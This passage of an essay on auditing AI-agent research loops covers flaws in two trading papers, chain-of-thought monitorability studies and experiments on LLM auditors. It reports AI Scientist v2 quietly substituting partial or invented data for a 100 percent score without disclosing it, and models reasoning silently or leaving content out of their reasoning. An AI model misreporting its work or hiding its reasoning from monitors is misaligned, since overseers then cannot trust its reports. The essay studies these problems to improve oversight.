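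The researchers treat everything from 2021 onwards as out-of-sample and write that their main reporting emphasises a "stricter" window starting in January 2023, but their headline figure covers all four years. Their quarterly results suggest that they did not pick the more flattering window. The strategy's annual return fell from about 70 percent in 2021 and 2022 to 49 percent in 2023 and 2024, but its volatility fell enough that the Sharpe ratio rose from about 3.0 to 3.3.

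There is also a smaller discrepancy between the same quarterly results and the text. For 2023 and 2024, the quarterly results compound to a gain of 122 percent before costs and 89 percent after, while the text gives approximately 139 and 75 percent. A file of daily returns would show which figures are right.

Finally, the paper gives neither the name of the language model that proposed the signals nor the date its training data ends. Most of the signals are simple measures of unusual trading volume, which a researcher could have thought of in 2020 without hindsight. Model memory is therefore a less pressing concern here than the trading price.

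### Auditing the cryptocurrency signals

Huang and colleagues improve on several of these points. They name the model, GPT-5.4, and wait a day before trading. They fix the costs and data splits in a file that the agent cannot change, and keep failed candidates in the log. They also report that the strategy does well only when it gives every token equal weight, and performs poorly when it weights them by market value.

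The researchers exclude tokens with fewer than 180 days of history or with average daily volume below a threshold. The volume screen could be a serious leak, depending on the period over which they calculated that average.

Suppose the threshold is $1 million a day, and two tokens each trade $100,000 a day in January 2024. One becomes popular and averages $3 million a day over the full sample, while the other collapses. A screen based on the full sample keeps the first and drops the second, so a formula that buys small tokens in January 2024 can buy only the one that later succeeded. A screen based on past volume would treat both tokens the same.

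This matters because the agent's main finding was that small, thinly traded tokens tend to outperform. In the test years, the tokens the strategy bought lost 10.4 percent a year, while those it sold short lost 52.9 percent. Either a real effect or a screen that removed small tokens that later failed could produce this gap. The researchers could distinguish the two by rerunning the test with a dated list of eligible tokens.

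The search kept 25 signals after five rounds, and the paper shows the nine with the highest Sharpe ratios in the test period. It does not give the total number of candidates. Ranking the signals this way is harmless if the reader knows how to interpret it. If all 25 were independent and had a true ratio of 1, luck would add about 1.4 to the best score over two years, bringing it to about 2.4, close to the 2.41 of the top signal in the table.

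It would be more serious if the researchers had also used the ranking to build the portfolio, which their wording doesn't rule out. The result is some evidence that they didn't. The nine displayed signals have an average Sharpe ratio of 2.0 and none scored below 1.7, yet the portfolio scored only 1.55. Combining nine good strategies usually gives a ratio at least as high as their average. Trading costs may explain part of the shortfall, but the portfolio probably also included weaker signals, as expected if the researchers chose its signals without looking at the test years.

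The role of the 2023 validation data is also unclear. One section treats these data as diagnostic only, while another describes using them to tune settings and select models. Either use would leave the later test years untouched.

The table of trading fees is harder to reconcile with the main result. After a fee of 0.05 percent, the strategy returns 44.5 percent a year with volatility of 28.7 percent. At a fee of 0.1 percent, the table gives a return of 1.6 percent and volatility of 2.8 percent. A higher fee alone would lower the return but barely change volatility, so the table must describe a different portfolio or use different units.

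The training data of GPT-5.4 may also cover much of the test period, which begins in 2024, and the paper gives no cutoff.

These questions show how little a reader can verify from a description of a log, though they don't prove that either paper's result is wrong. To answer most of the questions, the researchers would need to publish the log itself, the daily returns, a dated list of the assets and the end date of the model's training data.

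### Whether the logged reasons are real

Huang and Fan require their agent to give an economic explanation for each formula, and they argue that this filters out many patterns that arose by chance. But in their table, factors 6 and 10 have the same construction and come from different runs. Factor 6 is explained as a sign of mean reversion or mispricing, and factor 10 as a value or liquidity effect. This suggests that the filter is weak, because requiring an explanation excludes very little if the same formula can receive two different ones.

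A plausible explanation may also differ from what led the agent to its proposal. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a reader of the log might hope to find the real reason there.

That hope had some basis in early 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found in March that leading models had little control over what appeared in their written reasoning. A model that cannot edit its reasoning on request is less likely to be able to hide something there.

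Later tests were less encouraging. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening. In the technical paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

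One of these changes is that models can now solve harder problems without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The researchers give no figures on how often models leave content out unprompted.

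In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers expect the trend to continue. They found that better pretraining improves a model's ability to reason without writing, and that later training can increase its ability to control what it writes. They caution that both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor.

The results of these studies matter for research loops, although the studies did not test any. Deciding to weight a formula by trading volume takes far less than 40 minutes of thought, so an agent could easily do so without writing down why. The one-line reasons in most research logs are even weaker evidence, because the agent writes them for a reader, often after making its choice.

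Researchers can test a stated reason by changing the facts it refers to. In the running example, the agent wrote: "Six days beat five (0.81). Try weighting the fall by volume." A researcher could restore the log to that point, swap the two scores so that five days beat six, and run the round 50 times with each version. The repeats are needed because models often give different answers to identical inputs. If the agent proposes weighting by volume in 30 runs with the original scores and 29 with the swapped ones, the comparison probably had little to do with the proposal. If the number falls from 30 to 5, the comparison mattered.

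Such tests are worth the effort only when a conclusion depends on why the agent proposed a formula. A reader can check the formula's score without knowing the reason. The reason matters if the researchers present a good score as support for an economic theory that the agent supposedly set out to test.

### Whether auditors find the faults

A published log helps only if someone can find the faults in it. Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help an auditor. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects produced by automated research systems. Half of the projects contained the fault, so guessing would be right half the time. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

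| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a convenient benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Using test data in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Choosing a misleading measure of success | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did no better than chance when it had only the paper. With logs and code, it caught 78 percent of the faults but also flagged 30 percent of the clean projects. If 10 of 100 projects contained a fault, it would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 27. Such an audit can direct a human reviewer to suspicious projects, but it cannot establish that the rest are free of faults.

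The experiment probably overstates how well logs expose some faults. The systems rarely or never committed certain faults themselves, so Luo and colleagues planted them by editing the code and changing the logs to match. An agent that bypasses its log would not leave such clear evidence. On the other hand, Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old and fairly small model, so a current one may do better. The researchers always supplied the logs and code together, so their results do not show how much each contributed.

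They also found an unplanned example of why code matters. In one experiment, they secretly reversed 20 percent of the test labels, so no valid method should have scored much above 80 percent. In two runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 percent. The system had repeatedly used part of the data, or data it had invented, instead of the full set, and its papers did not always disclose this. Readers of those papers could tell that the score was suspicious only if they knew about the reversed labels, but the code showed the substitution.

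Finding the exact step that went wrong is harder than noticing that a run failed. Ren and colleagues cite a test of methods for tracing failures in runs by teams of agents. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of the failed runs, but the decisive step in only 14.2 percent.

Many papers leave out information that any auditor would need. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, checked 91 papers on trading with language models, 75 of which contained a trading test. About half of the 75 deducted no trading costs. (The share without costs was somewhat lower in the survey by Xia and colleagues, who found explicit costs in 47 of 80 systems.) The median test lasted 12 months. For 29 papers, Zhang could not tell from the text whether the model's training data ended before the test began.

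An auditor has to check what a reported trial count refers to. Of the 75 papers, 23 reported a count, but 13 of those counted repeats of the same configuration with different random seeds. Such repeats measure how much results vary from run to run, not how many ideas the search covered. Only ten papers gave the size of the search, and another seven reported a result adjusted for multiple tests. Five papers combined trading costs, some control for model memory and a trial count of any kind.

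Zhang used language models to classify the papers, and a script confirmed that every supporting quotation appeared in the source. This check prevents invented quotations but not mistaken judgements. The papers come from one curated collection, and Zhang sells research tools that address some of these problems. Others can check the counts using the published classifications.

Zhang's audit also shows how a record made in advance can help correct an error. One hypothesis was that most papers whose test might overlap with the model's training data would not control for memory. The first version of the analysis script put the share that did not at 100 percent, because it had selected papers by the property it was supposed to measure. The plan registered before the study specified a different selection rule, so Zhang could correct the script without inventing a rule after seeing the result. The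 corrected share was 98 percent.

Experience in medicine shows that records prevent misreporting only if someone checks results against them. Leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials since 2005, partly to stop them from quietly changing which outcomes a trial was meant to measure. In the COMPare project, published in 2019, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials that had appeared in five leading journals over six weeks, comparing the outcomes in each article with those the researchers had specified in advance.

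In 58 of the 67 trials, the discrepancies were serious enough for the team to write to the journal. On average, the articles correctly reported 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes without declaring them. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The registered plans made the changes detectable, but editors and reviewers had missed them or let them pass.

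For a research loop, a program could do much of this comparison before publication. It could find the finalist in the gateway's log, recompute its score, compare the paper's trial count with the log's, and list every time the holdout was read before the final choice. A person would still have to find out when a volume screen took effect or what the model had read, because a log can match the paper perfectly without recording either.
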